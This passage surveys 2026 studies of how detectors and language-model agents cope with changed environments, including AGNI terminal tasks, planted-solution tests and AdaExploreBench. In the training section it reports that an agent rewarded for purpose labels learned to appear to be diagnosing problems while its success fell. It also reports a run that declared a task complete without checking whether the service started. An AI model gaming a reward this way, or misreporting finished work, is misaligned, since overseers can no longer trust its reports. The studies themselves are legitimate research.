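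A new detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUC, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It predicts each transition both forwards and backwards in time and looks for unusual differences between the two predictions. Mittag and colleagues recommend a forward-only version, which did about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner. The forward-only version scores how improbable each transition is under its model, subtracts the average score for the same step in clean episodes, divides by the standard deviation at that step, and averages the absolute value of the result over the last 20 steps.

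Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised ACTI's AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium strength, but added four steps of delay. Calibrating each step separately added 0.009 to the AUC and shortened the delay by 16 steps. This calibration works because every episode starts in a similar way, so step 300 of one flight is comparable with step 300 of another. An underwater vehicle on a long mission has no such schedule, so its steps are not comparable in this way.

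The follow-up also provides less evidence about the hardest faults than its size suggests. Mittag and colleagues fixed the strength of each fault before running any detector, and dropped 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment because they couldn't control the effect well enough. They excluded delayed readings and action-conditioned dynamics from four of the six environments. Only noise, dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator remained in all six, and the overall averages are based on these four.

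In both studies, simulated faults occur one at a time and begin at a fixed step. The code and the list of faults are public, and Mittag and colleagues warn that future detectors could be fitted to them. They recommend testing on kinds of fault that the detectors' designers haven't seen, as SAIL-ON's evaluators did.

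## Language-model agents when their computer environment has changed

A language-model agent can operate a computer through a terminal, a text window for typing commands. The model reads the task, writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command, until it decides it has finished. Such an agent usually has no separate novelty detector, a program that scores how strange each output is and compares the score with a threshold. So if a folder has become read-only, the agent will detect the change only if the model recognises, while working out its next command, that the output doesn't fit what it expected.

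The model can compare the output with expectations it learned in training, from text about computers and from practice on similar tasks. For example, it expects a folder called "workspace" to accept new files. It rarely states these expectations, and often reveals them only through the commands it chooses. Because they are about computers in general, the agent can't use them to determine whether this particular computer was different yesterday.

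The model can also compare the output with the text of the current session, which contains the instructions, the commands and outputs so far, and often the agent's own reasoning. This text is a more exact memory than the model's weights, but it normally starts empty with each task.

### How AGNI breaks a working plan

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated pipeline that alters terminal tasks to test the expectations an agent has from training. A random change to a computer might not affect the agent, or might make the task impossible, so AGNI starts from a successful run and looks for something the run relied on.

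Each task has an instruction, an environment and a grading script that checks the result. The language model GPT-5.5 first attempts each task eight times, and AGNI drops the tasks that GPT-5.5 never solves. GPT-5.5 then reads the runs and lists assumptions that the instruction doesn't guarantee. For example, saving results in the workspace folder works only if the folder is writable. AGNI makes the folder read-only, leaves the instruction and success criterion unchanged, and writes an adapted solution. Other changes affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, or how programs behave.

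AGNI keeps a changed task only if

- the adapted solution passes,
- the original solution fails,
- GPT-5.5 passes at least one of eight new attempts, and
- every attempt that passes adapts to the change, and no attempt tries to cheat the grader.

AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, so the results can't show how often ordinary software updates make an agent fail. GPT-5.5 rated 72 per cent of the final 345 changes as recognisable from real deployments or even better documented, which suggests that the changes are fairly realistic.

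The agents under test also never saw the original environment before the changed one, so they did not experience a change. The computer differs from what they learned to expect, as an oddly configured computer would for a new employee.

### Success before and after the change

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks: ET-eval (140 pairs of original and changed tasks), TB-Lite (118) and TB-2 (87). Each model attempted each task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed, before and after the change.

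| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
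| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

A model's skill at the original tasks only partly predicts how well it copes with a change. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower after the environment changed.

GPT-5.5's results are hard to compare with the others. AGNI put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage by aiming the changes at assumptions it had made, but also favoured it by keeping only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve in both versions. The other models did encounter the changes. Between 91 and 99 per cent of attempts touched the changed part of the system, and at most 2.7 per cent of successful attempts avoided it.

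In a further test on ET-eval, Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instruction, without advice on how to handle it. They measured how much of the loss this recovered:

ρ = (P_disclosed − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed),

where each P is a success rate. If a model passes 90 per cent of the original tasks, 60 per cent of the changed ones and 81 per cent once it knows about the change, then ρ = 21/30 = 0.7. The average across the models was 0.717, with a range from 0.592 to 0.821. Most of the loss therefore disappears when the agent knows what is different. This doesn't mean that agents failed to see the evidence, because the description also spares them the work of interpreting it.

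### A search that finds nothing

In one TB-Lite task, the agent has to count the log-file lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI changed the files' text encoding from the usual UTF-8 to UTF-16, so each letter now has a zero byte after it. The standard search program, grep, looks for the letters of ERROR next to one another, doesn't find them, and reports a count of zero without printing an error message.

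An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini got these zeros and checked them by inspecting the raw bytes of a file. It found the marker that identifies UTF-16, decoded the text and counted again. The new counts were 4, 3 and 8, and the agent passed all three tests.

An agent running on GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also found the zeros suspicious. It ran more grep searches, got more zeros, and concluded that the logs contained none of the words. The extra searches added no independent evidence because they all relied on the same false assumption about the encoding.

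Some changes show up only if the agent checks for them. In another task, the agent builds a web service. The build succeeds, but a hidden setting makes the service crash when it starts. One GPT-5.5 run started the service, read the error message and fixed the problem. Another checked that the finished file existed and declared the task complete, so it never saw the error.

### From evidence to a new plan

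To find out where attempts went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on changed ET-eval tasks. An agent "recognises" a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, "diagnoses" it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a fix, and "revises" its plan when its new method gets past the obstacle.

| Share of attempts | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
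| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed something wrong equally often, but GPT-5.5 passed twice as many attempts. SAIL-ON's organisers had also found that detection and performance were only loosely related. Singh and colleagues emphasise the steps after recognition, and most of Grok-4.20's attempts failed at those steps.

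GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, failed 25.5 per cent of attempts and didn't recognise the change in 19.4 per cent. Nearly all of its successes came from attempts with a diagnosis, so attempts without recognition must account for roughly three quarters of its failures. The same calculation for Grok-4.20 gives about 30 per cent. GPT-5.5's main remaining weakness was therefore failing to notice the change. In Boult and colleagues' terms, the changes it missed are ignored novelties.

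The weaker models also tended to repeat failed approaches or give up. Grok-4.20 retried a failed approach in 41 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared itself finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.5. Revising a plan without diagnosing the change worked less often. GPT-OSS-120B passed 64 per cent of the attempts in which it diagnosed the change and revised its plan, but 22 per cent of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. That difference may be partly because obvious faults are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

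More reasoning before each command helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini passed 41.5 per cent of the changed tasks at its low reasoning setting and 61.9 per cent at its high one, but Kimi-2.6 did best at its medium setting.

The judge was told what had changed and whether the attempt had passed, which may have influenced its labels, although its instructions required evidence from the run for each one. It labelled only runs in changed environments, so its labels can't be used to calculate a false positive rate.

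### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that pass. They varied the training tasks and tested the resulting models on ET-eval. "Share kept" is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the success rate on the originals.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share kept |
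|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO on unchanged tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO on unchanged tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, every task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with purpose labels | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary practice improved both success rates but didn't make the model any more robust in relative terms. Singh and colleagues report that the gap between the two rates grew from 29 to 46 percentage points. But a model that starts at 36 per cent can't lose more than 36 points, so the share of its success rate that the model keeps is a fairer comparison here. Practice on changed tasks more than doubled that share.

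ECHO, a variant of the training, also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print, which is close to what a world model does. A model trained this way only on unchanged tasks did almost as well on changed tasks as a model that had practised on them. ECHO also improved performance on the original tasks, and Singh and colleagues didn't test whether better predictions made the model quicker to notice a change.

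With purpose labels, the agent must state whether each command is meant to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Rewarding particular labels was less successful. In one case, the agent received an extra reward for trying new fixes after it had labelled a command as a diagnosis or revision. It then used those labels soon after 88 per cent of failed commands, up from 32 per cent, but its success rate on changed tasks fell to 25.1 per cent. The agent had learned to look as if it were diagnosing problems, and the reward didn't depend on whether its diagnoses were right.

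AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of change. The gains were also small on the harder TB-Lite tasks, where practice on both versions raised the success rate from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

### Agents that pass over a planted answer

AGNI's changes block the agent's plan, which gives it a reason to investigate, but an unexpected discovery can also be helpful. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution in the agent's environment and recorded whether the agent found it and then opened or ran it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the solution was a file in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for everyday tasks, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to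 this task".

They tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning with extra training, making ten attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Attempts that found the solution | Attempts that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. On AppWorld and SWE-Bench, agents ignore the solutions they discover in most attempts, even under the best settings. Engländer and colleagues state this as a general finding, but it is too strong for Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 found the solution in 78.6 per cent of attempts and used it in 49.9 per cent, or about 63 per cent of the attempts in which it had found it.

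An agent may also be right to ignore a planted answer. A person who finds an answer key during an exam should leave it alone, and a cautious agent has reason to distrust an unexplained script. To test this explanation, Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' reasoning in cases where they had found the solution but not used it. No agent wrote that it suspected a trap, and between 0.2 and 4.9 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark, preferred their own approach. In at least half of the classified cases, the reasoning didn't mention the solution.

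That evidence covers only what agents write down. Training against cheating could discourage a model from opening an answer file even if the model never states a reason. Renaming the Terminal-Bench solution file "README.md", a name that agents routinely open, gave a better test. Agents that avoid answer keys have no reason to avoid a file with that name, but GPT-OSS-120B used it in 37.5 per cent of attempts, almost the same as before. More reasoning also led agents to use the solution more often, from 11 per cent of attempts at the low setting to 37 per cent at the high one. Both results suggest that agents on Terminal-Bench failed to use the solution because of inattention. In some of the AppWorld cases, agents may plausibly have been avoiding cheating, because the help text there describes the command as the answer.

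Asking GPT-OSS-120B to reflect when the file first appeared raised its use of the file to 53 per cent, and instructing it to run the file raised this to 95 per cent. On the original Terminal-Bench, which had no planted answers, an instruction to investigate every file raised success from 41.4 to 44.5 per cent. On SWE-Bench, agents given a dedicated file-editing tool solved more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found.

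Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training, one of which removed files during a task and put them back later. None increased the use of planted solutions. Engländer's team trained on example runs, whereas Singh and colleagues rewarded success on tasks that an agent couldn't solve without responding to the change. An agent can ignore a planted solution, though, and carry on with a plan that still works, as WorldCloner did when it kept to its old route after the lava had become harmless.

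### Rules that change during the session

In AGNI and the planted-solution tests, the environment is already unusual when the agent starts. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes it partway through the session, so the agent has to compare new results with earlier ones.

For each case, the agent sees several readings and chooses one of four actions, ordered from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines the best action. The rule may add up the readings, require all or any of them to pass a limit, or consider them in order of priority. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well every action would do. At some point, the rule changes without notice. One of the readings that matter is replaced by another, and a third reading reverses its effect, so that a high value now calls for a weaker action.

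Calibrated accuracy is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. Change recognition, also out of 100, rewards an agent for reporting the real changes and penalises wrong reports.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Test cases | Old test cases repeated after the change | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88.1 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 99.0 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
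| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113.4 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 22.8 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

For the six best models, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, the models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. The agents could see their results getting worse, but in 36 per cent of the episodes that Wang and colleagues analysed for this, the agents described the same rule before and after the change.

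An agent can check for a change directly by repeating an old test case. If the result is different, the rule must have changed. The same result doesn't rule out a change, because the case may not depend on the part of the rule that changed. Agents recognised more changes in episodes where they repeated more old cases, but GPT-6-Luna repeated fewer than one per episode on average.

More testing alone didn't help. When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to test before every batch, the average number of test cases rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by two points. They suspect the agents chose uninformative cases, but didn't measure this directly.

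The contents of the session text mattered more. In the standard test, the software removes completed cases from the text and keeps only the agent's results and its own test cases. Leaving the completed cases in raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, but Qwen3.8-27B got worse and almost stopped repeating old tests. Evidence from before the change stays in the text and is as easy to read as later evidence, and an agent that trusts both equally will keep applying a rule that no longer holds.

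Removing the change raised average accuracy by 6.2 points. GPT-6-Sol barely improved, so most of its errors came from difficulty learning the rule in the first place.

AdaExploreBench tested the most recent models of the three studies, followed by AGNI and then the planted-solution study. None of them tested any Claude model, and all three omit several other systems near the top of current rankings. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), an October report on a ranking by user votes, lists Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, none of which the studies tested.

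### Environments that are openly unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. Expectations about ordinary computers are of little use. The agent knows from the start that it has to explore, so it doesn't need to detect that anything is unfamiliar.

People can solve all of the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. GPT-5.5, the strongest model on AGNI's original tasks, scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger ddxgz cites in *gap between human frontier models*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the standard software for running the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

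An agent's score depends partly on what it can remember. The standard software lets a model carry forward notes it selects. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings tripled GPT-5.6's scores without changing the model. They kept its earlier reasoning available and condensed older text when the session grew long. Astra's score also rose, to 99.9 per cent, with software that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers.

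These scores can't replace a test of hidden changes. ARC Prize's organisers point out that the games are closed and deterministic. An agent that treats everything as new also has no false assumption to give up. The GPT-5.5 agent with the log files needed only a routine conversion of the text, but it first had to doubt a search program that appeared to be working. Astra's score doesn't show whether Astra would have doubted that program.
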